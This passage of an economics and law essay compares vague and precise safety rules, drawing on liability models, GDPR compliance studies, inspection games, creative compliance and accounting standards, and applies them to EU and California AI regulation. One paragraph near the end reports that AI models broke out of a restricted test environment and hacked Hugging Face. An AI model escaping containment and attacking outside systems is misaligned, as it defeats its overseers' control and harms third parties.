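Shavell showed that a known requirement reduces this problem. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for harm however careful it was, so care only makes a payment less likely. A negligence rule removes liability for any injurer that took the required care. A firm may therefore comply in full even when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. In the worked example, it will do so as long as it expects to pay at least a quarter of the harm.

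Vagueness removes much of this advantage. A firm that expects to pay half the harm chooses a care level of 1.00 under a known requirement, 0.71 under strict liability, where it is liable for every accident, and only 0.66 under a vague requirement with σ = 1. Shavell assumed that firms know the required level of care, and for firms with few assets his result seems to depend heavily on that assumption.

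Having few assets and rarely being caught are slightly different problems, although the half-the-harm calculation treats them alike. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that limited assets cap what a firm pays, while a low chance of being caught reduces every expected payment in proportion. The two have identical effects only if care makes accidents less likely but not less harmful, and if spending on care does not reduce the assets available to pay victims.

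Suppose a precaution would cut the harm from an accident from €100 million to €50 million. A firm with €10 million in assets loses everything either way, so the precaution saves it nothing. A wealthy firm that is caught one time in ten expects to save €5 million. Limiting the number of people who can use a new AI model is largely a precaution of this kind, because it restricts how much damage a fault can do.

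The prospect of bankruptcy can also lead a firm to spend more on care. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on testing. The firm therefore bears less than the full cost of testing and may even test too much. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that this can partly offset the effect of rarely being caught.

A legal cap on payments has much the same effect as a shortage of assets. The EU AI Act limits fines, so they could give even a rich developer no further reason to prevent harm beyond that limit, though it might still fear lawsuits or lost customers.

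Shavell considered several remedies, all of which have weaknesses. Compulsory insurance works if insurers can observe a firm's care and set its premium accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured firm may take less care than it would if it risked its own small assets. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case, such as the owner of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but would cause only about $100,000 on average. Making a parent company liable helps if the parent has money and can control the firm.

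Direct safety regulation does not depend on a firm's assets if the firm must take the required steps before it may operate. Neither the EU nor California requires approval before a release, so a developer with few assets to lose can still go ahead and be judged later.

### When the choice is whether to act at all

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that vagueness can also improve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a product or sign a contract. His main example comes from EU competition law, which exempts some restrictive contracts between suppliers and distributors if the firms' market shares are below 30 per cent. Firms know their own shares, but they cannot be sure what share the European Commission will calculate, because that depends on how it defines the market.

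Lang compares a firm with a 25 per cent share that gains little from such a contract and a firm with a 35 per cent share that gains a lot. If the Commission measured shares perfectly, the smaller firm would sign even for a small gain, and a large enough penalty would deter the larger firm despite its larger gain.

Now suppose the Commission's estimate can be wrong by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with every error equally likely, and that the penalty is €100 million. The smaller firm has a 25 per cent chance of a penalty and signs only if it gains more than €25 million. The larger firm has a 75 per cent chance and signs only if it gains more than €75 million. If their gains are €10 million and €90 million, the smaller firm gives up its contract and the larger one signs, so the Commission has screened the firms by their gains even though it cannot observe them.

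Lang proves that a small amount of this uncertainty raises welfare if the authority sets the best threshold. In his numerical example the gain ranges from 30 to 305 per cent, depending on how much weight the authority gives to firms' profits and how firms are distributed. The example uses evenly spread gains and errors, which suit the argument, and Lang says vagueness would not bring welfare so close to the ideal in general. He also warns that uncertainty could lead firms to waste money on safeguards and evidence, and could make officials less accountable.

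The model differs from that of Calfee and Craswell, who took the threshold as given and assumed that every firm gained the same from an action. Uncertainty therefore could not separate different types of firm in their model.

Lang's result also assumes that, among firms with the same market share, those that gain more do not also cause more harm. This assumption could easily fail in AI. A developer may be eager to release a model early because it skipped expensive precautions or because it expects others to bear the damage. Since vagueness selects for firms with more to gain, a vague threshold would then let through the developers that a regulator most wanted to stop.

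### Whether real firms sort this way

Economists model firms as calculating actors that differ only in their costs, gains or exposure to liability. Researchers on enforcement have usually sorted firms by motive and competence instead. In *The Criminology of Regulation*, Simpson and van Rooij (2026) write that many of the founding ideas about why firms comply came from criminology.

The best-known typology comes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who in 1984 described three kinds of firm that break rules. "Amoral calculators" break a rule when doing so is profitable. "Political citizens" usually obey but resist rules they consider unreasonable. Incompetent firms mean to comply but fail because they are badly managed. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin asked whether each firm is willing to comply and whether it is well informed about what the law requires.

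Baldwin's questions help to show differences between firms that the cost models miss. A willing, well-informed firm can use the freedom in a vague rule to do what works best. A willing but ill-informed firm does not know how to use that freedom, which fits Boussalis and colleagues' finding that people edited documents better when they had specific instructions. Such a firm may take too little care even if care is cheap and it expects to pay for every accident. An unwilling, well-informed firm comes closest to the careless firm of the models, because it knows how seldom the authority acts. A political citizen may read its own idea of reasonable conduct into a vague rule, much as in the projection channel.

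The types matter because a regulator might treat them differently, advising ill-informed firms and penalizing unwilling ones early. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, explain that this can be more efficient than starting gently with every firm and getting stricter only with those that don't respond. But they also cite research on nursing homes that questioned whether the reasons for breaking rules are distinct. If a company is calculating about one duty and incompetent at another, an inspector cannot assign it to one type and respond accordingly.

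It is also unclear how many firms are willing to comply. Regulators around the world repeat a rule of thumb attributed to Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Under this rule, 20 per cent of firms will always comply, 5 per cent will try to evade, and the other 75 per cent will comply if they think the 5 per cent will be caught. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, checked Bowles's memoir and found that he had no study behind his figures and was describing how individual motorists, not firms, responded to a wartime ban on driving for pleasure. Bowles also put the dishonest share at 2 or 3 per cent, not 5.

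That ban was close to a vague rule, since a police officer could hardly tell a pleasure trip from a visit to a sick relative. The lesson Bowles drew was to avoid laws that nobody can enforce.

Coglianese suspects that firms commonly break the rules. He cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that perhaps 75 per cent of major polluters violate their requirements every year. In an earlier article, *Building Better Compliance*, he expected more resistance where breaches are hard to detect and compliance is expensive. The models predict the same for firms with costly care or little fear of paying. However, the estimate does not measure how serious the violations were, and it does not compare firms' care with their costs, as a test of Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model would require.

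*Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted, provides some evidence about which firms want vague rules. Smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and more influential developers often preferred uncertainty.

The worked example does not easily explain the larger developers' preference. At σ = 1, a vague requirement costs a firm less than a known one only if its care costs more than about 2.7 times the average, or if it expects to pay less than about 37 per cent of the harm it is liable for. Large developers could meet the second condition if the harm they might cause is far greater than any fine or judgment they expect. They may also expect to influence how officials interpret a vague rule, which small firms cannot do. The models leave out this influence.

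## Duties that inspectors cannot easily check: evidence from data protection

The models so far measure care on a single scale, but most safety laws impose several duties at once, and an inspector can check some of them in minutes and others hardly at all. Firms can then choose minimal compliance, doing what inspectors can easily check and little more. Data protection law is a good place to look for this because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, applies a precise duty and a vague one to the same document.

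A privacy policy explains what a firm does with people's personal data. The GDPR lists what a policy must contain, including the firm's contact details, its legal basis for using the data and how long it will keep them. An official can check for each of these items. The policy must also be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language", and there is no checklist for these qualities.

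### A game between a firm and an inspector

Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, describe the situation as an inspection game. A firm chooses which of the two duties to meet, and a regulator chooses which to audit. Neither sees the other's choice first. The policy is worth v to the firm, and meeting each duty costs k, which is less than half of v. A regulator that audits a neglected duty does not always discover the breach. The chance of discovery is more than one half for both duties, but higher for disclosure than for readability. If the regulator discovers a breach, the firm ends up with nothing.

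Suppose the policy is worth 100, and an audit finds missing disclosures 80 per cent of the time and unreadable language 60 per cent of the time. Meeting each duty costs a diligent firm 20, a middling firm 30 and a careless firm 40.

A well-funded regulator audits both duties. If a firm neglects one, it will be readability, because the regulator is less likely to notice. The firm then has a 40% chance of keeping 100 − k and otherwise keeps nothing, whereas meeting both duties gives it 100 − 2k for certain. Meeting both is better if k is below 37.5. (In general, the limit is v × r / (1 + r), where r is the chance that the regulator discovers unreadable language.) The diligent and middling firms therefore comply in full, and the careless firm meets only the disclosure duty.

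A poorly funded regulator can audit only one duty, so it must choose which one unpredictably. If it always audited disclosure, firms would skip readability, and the regulator would then do better to audit readability instead. In the example's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, the regulator audits readability four times in seven and disclosure three times in seven. The chance of discovery is then 34 per cent whichever duty a firm neglects, so a firm that meets only one duty keeps 100 − k about 66 per cent of the time. Meeting both duties is better only if k is below about 25.5, so only the diligent firm complies in full.

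| Firm's average payoff | Meets both duties | Meets disclosure only, regulator audits both | Meets disclosure only, regulator audits one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent firm (k = 20) | 60 | 32 | 53 |
| Middling firm (k = 30) | 40 | 28 | 46 |
| Careless firm (k = 40) | 20 | 24 | 39 |

When the regulator is poorly funded, the middling and careless firms meet only the disclosure duty four times in seven and only the readability duty three times in seven. When the regulator has more money, the middling firm complies fully, but the careless firm always meets only the disclosure duty, so its policies become more complete and less readable.

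This preference for the duty that is easier to check is mild, and it depends on the regulator auditing the harder duty more often. Ganglmair and colleagues point out that a regulator might never audit readability because it finds readability too hard to judge. Every firm would then neglect it. In the example, even the diligent firm would keep 80 by ignoring readability and 60 by respecting it, so it would need another reason to write clearly, such as customers who read the policy.

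The firm in this game knows what a readable policy is and is unsure only whether the regulator will discover a bad one, so the model covers enforcement uncertainty but not legal uncertainty. The regulator also never mistakes a readable policy for an unreadable one, although such mistakes are likely under a vague duty and would make compliance less worthwhile. The penalty for a breach is severe, as the firm loses everything. If the penalty were 30 instead, a firm facing audits of both duties would skip readability whenever it cost more than 18, which is 60 per cent of 30.

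### What German firms did in 2018

Ganglmair and colleagues tested the model on 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and mid-2021. They took the texts from the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages and included only firms with at least one policy from before May 2018 and one from after. The average firm had 36 employees.

To measure disclosure, the researchers used software to sort paragraphs into 50 topics and counted how many topics each policy covered. They also counted words, giving more weight to paragraphs on topics that the GDPR requires. They estimated that after May 2018 policies covered about 50 per cent more topics and contained almost 80 per cent more relevant text. These figures are approximations from regressions that use logarithms, and an exact conversion gives rises of about 63 and 118 per cent. They found no such jump in 2016, when EU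 legislators passed the GDPR, which suggests that most firms waited until regulators could enforce it.

Ganglmair and colleagues measured readability with two scores. One is the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. Some American states use the English version to regulate insurance contracts. The other score combines sentence length with the share of words that have seven or more syllables. To choose it, they had 14 people make about 4,000 comparisons between pairs of short passages from the policies, then found the formula that best predicted the answers.

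The readability of privacy policies hardly changed. The Flesch score got about 4 per cent worse, equivalent to adding one and a half words to every sentence. The other score improved by 0.4 per cent, equivalent to cutting about a quarter of a word from each sentence. The policies remained about as hard to read as decisions of the German constitutional court. The GDPR's own German text is also very hard to read.

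Firms' policies also became more similar in readability. Among firms whose policies had been more readable than the median, the Flesch score fell by about 10 per cent, while among the rest it rose by 2 per cent. This seems to differ from Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, in which a vague requirement lets firms differ according to their costs. One plausible reason is that many firms copied similar wording from templates and law firms.

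The convergence could also be partly regression to the mean. Sorting firms by their earlier scores puts some in the top half only because they happened to score well at the time, and their later scores would fall anyway. Ganglmair and colleagues reply that the gap between the two groups was fairly constant before 2018. But one would expect a steady gap in those years because the groups were sorted by those same scores, so this doesn't rule out regression to the mean.

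### Did scrutiny make the difference?

If firms neglected readability because they expected nobody to check it, those that expected more attention should have neglected it less. Ganglmair and colleagues first measured expected attention by the number of cases the British data protection regulator had pursued in each industry before the GDPR, assuming that German regulators would be interested in the same industries. The Flesch score fell by 4.5 per cent in industries with no British cases, 4.8 per cent in those with a medium number and 3.2 per cent in those with the most, so the decline did not shrink steadily as the number of cases rose.

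Germany's 16 states offer a better test, because each has its own data protection authority, and these authorities enforce the same vague text with very different budgets. In states that spent more per firm, the Flesch score fell less, while disclosure was about the same. Ganglmair and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the effect is small. Their estimate implies that an extra €30 per firm, which is most of the gap between the poorest and richest authorities in 2018, would have reduced the fall from about 4.2 to 3.6 per cent. If budgets made no difference, chance could still produce a result this strong almost one time in ten. The other readability score showed no clear effect of budgets.

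Data protection authorities may also have been short of money everywhere. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2025), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, report that the authorities' average budget per inhabitant almost tripled over the study period, yet the authorities still complained of tight finances in their annual reports. The GDPR had given them many new tasks, including investigating complaints from individuals.

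The main comparison, of German firms' policies before and after May 2018, has no control group because the GDPR applied to all of the firms from the same day. This is a minor problem for the result on disclosure, since few other events could explain such a large jump within a single quarter. It is a bigger problem for the result on readability, because readability barely changed and there are several possible reasons why.

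Ganglmair and colleagues consider three alternative explanations: regulators may not care about readability, readable legal writing may cost more, or the scores may miss what readers find clear. They argue that none of these would explain why firms facing more scrutiny or better-funded regulators scored better. But those differences are modest and appear mainly in one score, so they support the argument only weakly.

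The two duties may also conflict. A policy that explains the legal basis for processing and the right to data portability will contain more long words than one that doesn't. The model treats the duties as separate, each with its own cost. If disclosing more makes a policy harder to read, some of the firms whose scores fell may have been trying to meet both duties.

Regulators could have made the readability duty easier to check. An EU advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, suggested that firms could use "readability testing". Gambato and colleagues note that it did not specify a score, although linguists have developed dozens. Texas requires insurance contracts to score at least 40 on the English Flesch scale. With a minimum score like that, an inspector could check a policy in seconds, but a firm could pass by splitting its sentences without making the policy any clearer.

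### The same websites in ten countries

Online tracking allows a cleaner comparison, because the firms stay the same and only the law changes. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. They observed each site for a minute without clicking on anything and counted its connections to companies that track users for advertising, analytics or social media.

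The sites made an average of 4.8 such connections when the visitor appeared to be in Germany or Spain, and 9.7 in the other eight countries. In California, where the law lets sites track visitors until they object, the average was 11.7. The same companies took more care where European law applied. Because the sites were the same, the gap cannot come from European visitors choosing more careful firms.

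The text of the law does not seem to explain all of this. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea also require sites to ask for consent before tracking, but tracking there was well above that in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues classify enforcement as high in Germany and Spain, medium in South Korea and low in the other four. In South Korea, 76 per cent of popular local sites connected to at least one tracker, but under 2 per cent displayed a cookie banner, the notice that asks visitors for consent.

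The study by Yu and colleagues supports the claim that websites track much less where a consent law and an active regulator exist together. The title of Help Net Security's article, *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, goes further than this evidence allows. Both EU countries in the study have active regulators, so Yu and colleagues could not compare a strongly enforced GDPR with a weakly enforced one. Brazil, whose law is closely modelled on the GDPR, is the closest comparison, but it also differs from Germany in the size of its fines, the age of its law and its importance to advertisers.

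Tracking is also easy to detect. Software can record every connection a website makes, as Yu and colleagues' software did, so an official can catch a breach without judging how clearly anything is written. In this respect, the duty not to track without consent is more like the duty to disclose than the duty to write readably.

Cookie banners are a weaker sign of compliance. On 36 sites visited from Germany, ignoring the banner reduced tracker connections by 48.5 per cent compared with accepting it, so about half still occurred without consent. Some of these may have been lawful, but earlier researchers, whose work Yu and colleagues review, found sites that placed tracking cookies before asking and others that kept collecting data after users refused.

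Firms also differed in where they showed banners. Of the 420 sites that Yu and colleagues could compare in all ten countries, 119 displayed a banner in every country and 97 in none. Most of the others displayed one in only two or three countries, usually including Germany and Spain. The firms behind these sites take care only where the law requires it. The firms behind the 119 might be diligent, or they might find it cheaper to run one version of a website everywhere.

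### Compliance for show, and privacy officers with power

Besides privacy policies, large firms have compliance programmes, which consist of codes of conduct, training and staff who look for violations. In the United States, a firm can often reduce its legal liability by showing that its programme is "effective". In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that this reduction is unjustified, because there was little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct and growing evidence that they did not.

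Her explanation resembles the inspection game. The outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy, and judges and regulators struggle to tell afterwards whether the programme worked. Under the American sentencing guidelines for organisations, a violation does not by itself show that a programme was ineffective. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy the visible parts of a programme and continue as before. Managers may also prefer a weak programme if they gain from the misconduct and shareholders pay for it.

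Krawiec thought that most managers were sincere about obeying the law, but her argument implies that honest firms also have to add costly structures they may not need. Any large firm will have some violations, and a court may punish it harshly if its programme looks thinner than those of its competitors. A vague duty to be "effective" can therefore lead careless firms to buy window dressing and diligent firms to buy it on top of real safeguards.

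Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan took a much more favourable view of open-ended law in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies who were regarded as leaders in the field. At the time, the United States had no general privacy statute like the GDPR, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, relied on a broad power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. The officers said their job had grown beyond legal paperwork. Because nobody could say exactly what the FTC would object to next, companies depended on the officers' judgement, which gave the officers influence over senior managers and product design.

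Vagueness alone cannot have produced this result. H. Jeff Smith's *Managing Privacy* (1994) found that American companies neglected privacy when the law was also ambiguous. Enforcement was lax then, but by the time of Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews the FTC had become an active privacy regulator. States had also passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. These fairly specific rules exposed failures that companies could previously have kept quiet.

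Publicity of this kind works like a higher chance of detection. Suppose that, in the inspection game, the chance of discovering a breach of the vague duty rises from 60 to 75 per cent and the regulator audits both duties. The careless firm then complies in full, because it keeps 20 by meeting both duties and only 15 by meeting disclosure alone. An unreadable privacy policy, by contrast, rarely leads to news coverage. Few users read the policy closely enough to complain, and the firm can go for years without learning whether a regulator would have accepted it.

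Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers, who probably worked mostly for diligent firms and had some reason to describe their own role as important. Their interviews are good evidence of what a willing firm can do with a vague duty, but weak evidence about firms that would rather have a privacy officer in name only. The German data cover ordinary firms. Most have fewer than ten employees, and few have a specialist who could argue for clearer writing.

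The findings fit together if an open duty strengthens the position of people in a firm who already want to take it seriously, provided that a failure would eventually come to light. Without such people, or much chance of exposure, the firm falls back on measures an inspector can see. This is an inference from quite different kinds of evidence, and none of these studies tested it directly.

### Checking an AI developer

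Some duties in the AI laws are also easy to check and others hard. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training material. The table compares that summary with some of the EU's systemic-risk duties and some of California's.

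| Duty | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training material (EU) | Whether the summary exists | Whether it omits something important |
| Publish a safety protocol (California) | Whether the protocol covers the listed topics | Whether staff follow it when a release is urgent |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days (California) | The date of a report | Incidents that the developer never reports |
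| Test with state-of-the-art methods (EU) | Whether the developer ran tests | How hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave |
| Mitigate systemic risks (EU) | Whether the developer describes safeguards | Whether the safeguards work, and how much risk remains |

The German evidence suggests that developers will quickly produce the items in the middle column. A careless developer could publish a long protocol and run a standard set of tests but spend little on finding out whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. A diligent developer might spend more on the same documents because officials will ask for them, even if its engineers could reduce more risk with the money.

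Whether this happens depends partly on the EU's AI Office. A few days before the Office's enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said the AI safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

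The office has grown little since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that the safety unit had about 40 people in late September. Politis reports that this unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 staff together, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for 2030, according to Lawfare.

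Hiring is slow for reasons that money does not solve. The Commission's staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes the policy researcher Siddhi Pal describing the pool of European AI talent as "very small". The developers that the office supervises recruit from it too.

Despite these numbers, the AI Office is not a poorly funded regulator in the sense of the inspection game. It has dozens of people for a handful of frontier developers, so it can probably examine every important duty at each of them. By comparison, the German state authorities had less than one employee per thousand firms in 2018. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the Office's powers began.

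The office's weakness is more likely to be detection. Suppose it audits everything but recognises inadequate mitigation only three times in ten, which is below the range that Ganglmair and colleagues consider. By the same arithmetic as before, a firm would meet both the easy and the hard duty only if each cost less than about 23. The poorly funded regulator in the example audits only one duty but recognises bad work more often, and it achieves full compliance up to a cost of 25.5 per duty. Adding inspectors who can read documents would therefore help less than adding people who can test models.

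The law itself can also prevent detection. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Uuk's summary of the New York Times report describes this as a murky area for enforcement, because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The same newsletter reports a complaint by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, that enforcement was not at the level he would like. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

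The office has some ways to learn what documents leave out. Politis reports that it has set up one channel for whistleblowers at AI providers and another for companies that build products on their models, and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). An engineer who saw a developer cut its safety tests short knows more about whether those tests were adequate than an inspector who reads the report on them. If engineers use the whistleblower channel, neglecting the duties that are hard to check becomes riskier for a careless developer, even if the office hires nobody else.

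## Whether vagueness stops firms from gaming the rules

A regulator that struggles to judge whether firms have met a vague duty could replace it with a named test and a pass mark. Inspectors could then check compliance in an afternoon, but a careless developer would also learn exactly how little it has to do. It could prepare its model for that test and ignore every danger the test doesn't cover. The best argument for leaving a safety law vague is that a firm has more reason to pursue the law's purpose when it doesn't know the minimum it must do.

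### Obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls this kind of gaming *creative compliance*, which means arranging a business so that it satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet 2010) draws on some 25 years of interviews with lawyers, bankers, accountants and executives, who described regulation as an obstacle. One lawyer said that if the law gets in the way of a deal, the lawyer "must get round it".

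Banks have gamed the rules on capital. The Basel agreement of 1988 made banks hold capital against their loans and gave most credit to shares, because a bank in trouble does not have to repay its shareholders. By 1989 one bank had issued preference shares that were legally permanent, so that it could count them as the safest kind of capital, but were structured so that it could redeem them after five years. Later, banks designed securities that counted as debt for tax purposes and as equity under the banking rules.

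After the energy company Enron collapsed, American standard-setters tightened the accounting rules, and banks looked for gaps in the new text. The new rules required a company to include a separate legal vehicle in its own accounts if it held most of the vehicle's "variable interests", a measure of who bears the vehicle's risks and gains. In a 2003 research note, one bank considered spreading those interests among many parties without spreading the actual risks and gains, and called such a device the "holy grail".

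Precise rules can lead careful firms to game them too. A head of compliance at a major bank told McBarnet that investment bankers pressed young directors by asking why they weren't doing what everyone else did. A director who refuses has to explain why the company reports more debt than its rivals, although all of them obey the same rule.

McBarnet's remedy is a principle that overrides the rules, so that a company can meet every rule and still be in breach. British company law already had one, the requirement that accounts give a "true and fair view". David Tweedie, who chaired the Accounting Standards Board, often argued that this duty should override merely technical compliance. McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied the panel that enforced the accounting standards and found no case in which it had used the principle that way. The panel quite often put the rules first, rejecting companies'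 arguments that they had broken a rule in order to give a true and fair view. The principle therefore did not catch creative compliance, and it gave little protection to a company that honestly thought a rule would make its accounts misleading.

McBarnet attributes officials' caution about enforcing principles partly to their fear that critics will call their judgements subjective and retrospective. Lawyers can also interpret broad wording in their clients' favour, so she recommends principles only if officials will enforce them against firms that have followed the letter of the rules.

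### Keeping the marking scheme secret

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of the syllabus the examiners would test, because they would then have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy is useful. They modeled an employer and a worker, but the model fits a regulator and a developer reasonably well.

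Suppose a regulator wants a developer to guard against two hazards, and cares most about the one that gets less attention. The developer finds one hazard easier to work on, but the regulator does not know which. Effort on the harder hazard costs 1.2 times as much. (The developer's total cost is half the square of e + 1.2h, where e is its effort on the easier hazard and h its effort on the harder one.)

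If the regulator announces an equal reward for each hazard, the developer works only on the easier one. The regulator could pay 20 per cent more for the harder hazard, but a second developer that finds that hazard easy would then have even more reason to work only on it. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published menu of simple proportional rewards gets both developers to work on both hazards, however small the difference in cost.

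Suppose the regulator announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done and reward work on only one hazard, at double the rate. The average reward for each is unchanged, but a developer that has neglected a hazard gets nothing if the coin picks it. A developer that dislikes risk therefore works on both. It evens out its effort until an extra euro is worth 20 per cent more to it in the unlucky case than in the lucky one, which matches the extra cost of the harder work. The table gives the resulting efforts when the doubled reward is 1 per unit, where r measures how strongly the developer dislikes risk.

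| Reward scheme | Developer's attitude to risk | Effort on easier hazard | Effort on harder hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, equal rewards | Any | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Indifferent to risk (r = 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Dislikes risk (r = 1) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Coin toss | Strongly dislikes risk (r = 4) | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The coin toss slightly reduces total effort but spreads it far more evenly across hazards. Ederer and colleagues find a similar result if the regulator decides what to reward after seeing the results, instead of committing to a coin toss. The developer then balances its effort even more, because it expects the regulator to put more weight on whichever hazard the developer has neglected. This version is the closest to a principle that officials apply afterwards.

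If the regulator knows which hazard the developer finds easier, it does better to publish a higher reward for the other one than to rely on secrecy. If it cares less about balance between the hazards than the developer cares about the difference in cost, it should let each developer specialise. Secrecy also exposes the developer to extra risk, which the employer in the original model must offset with higher wages.

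The coin toss has no effect unless the developer dislikes risk enough. In the example, the developer does no work on the harder hazard unless r exceeds about 0.4. Economists often assume that large companies are close to indifferent to risk, and a firm with few assets has little to lose from an unlucky draw. A careless firm of that sort may be the least likely to respond. The random audits in Ganglmair and colleagues' inspection game have the same limit, because the firms in that game are indifferent to risk.

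The model also assumes that the developer knows the full list of hazards, that the regulator can measure work on each, and that only the weights are secret. A duty to "mitigate systemic risks" doesn't list the hazards, so a developer can neglect one and later deny that the duty covered it.

### What happens in company accounts

Accounting offers a good test of these arguments because countries have applied precise and open-ended standards to the same transaction. Until 2019, American companies had to show a lease as a purchase, with a matching debt, if it met any of several tests. One test was whether the lease ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life, so a company that wanted to report less debt could negotiate a lease for 74 per cent. International standards instead required this treatment if the lease passed substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership to the company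 using the asset.

Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that after the American standard appeared, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases (those treated as purchases) cut them sharply and took on more operating leases, which stayed off the balance sheet. The standard set a precise rule for which leases counted as capital, but it also moved those leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet, which gave companies a new reason to avoid them. The study shows that companies redesign their contracts when the accounting changes, but it cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

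In an experiment reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked chief financial officers to classify a lease under a more or a less precise standard. Officers who used the less precise standard agreed with each other more and were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which made the company look better. They worried about justifying their choice to regulators, whereas a precise threshold provides a ready defence. A strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, restrained officers under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

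In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated the lease case with 135 people who prepare accounts, over half of them chief financial officers, and also varied how the company rewarded its staff. The precise standard again led to more aggressive reporting when rewards were short-term, but the vaguer standard did so when rewards were tied to long-term performance. They suggest that people with long-term rewards think less about defending this year's choice to a regulator and more about the company's long-run goals.

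If that explanation is right, vagueness restrains people mainly because they fear being challenged early. A developer racing to release a model has strong short-term incentives, which is a reason to hold it to a vague duty, but only if its managers expect someone to question them soon.

Hunter and colleagues also review an experiment by Peytcheva (2018) that does not involve accounting. Participants classified an ambiguous picture as a duck or a rabbit and earned more for "rabbit". When the picture was fairly clear, precise and open-ended guidelines worked equally well. When it was unclear, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the open-ended guidelines. This supports using vague rules for hard cases that rule-writers cannot foresee, although participants, unlike firms, could not hire lawyers to defend the profitable answer.

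Evidence from practice is less favourable to vagueness. In 2002, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley published a survey in which 253 auditors described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings. Clients tended to structure transactions around precise standards, but when standards were imprecise they tended to rely on favourable judgements instead. Auditors tended to allow both. The vaguer standards changed how clients gamed the accounts but did not stop them.

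*The standard-setters' toolkit* examined leases in Australia and the UK as both countries adopted international accounting standards. One test also included Canada. Neither explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle nor removing precise thresholds materially increased the number of leases that companies treated as purchases. One possible reason is that companies and auditors kept using the old thresholds as a rule of thumb. In the experiments, by contrast, each officer judged one lease alone, without a house policy or an auditor's past decisions to follow. The field result matters more for AI law, because developers will also interpret their duties through advisers and habits. American standard-setters eventually dealt with the 74 per cent lease by putting operating leases on the balance sheet too, which removed much of the benefit of staying below the threshold.

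Lawsuits help explain why a vague standard might still restrain a company. In 2012, Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler compared class actions over alleged breaches of American accounting standards. Investors sued less often where the standards were more rules-based, which suggests that a detailed rule protects a company that can point to it. The researchers found no link between how rules-based the standards were and how the cases ended. According to Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), accounting cases settled for $71.5 million on average, compared with $38.4 million for other securities class actions, and lasted an average of 1,010 days instead of 768. The median settlements were much closer, at $8.1 million and $6.3 million, so a few very large cases account for most of the gap in the averages. When there is no detailed rule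 to point to, the risk of a lawsuit gives honest companies a reason to be cautious as well as those trying to game the standard.

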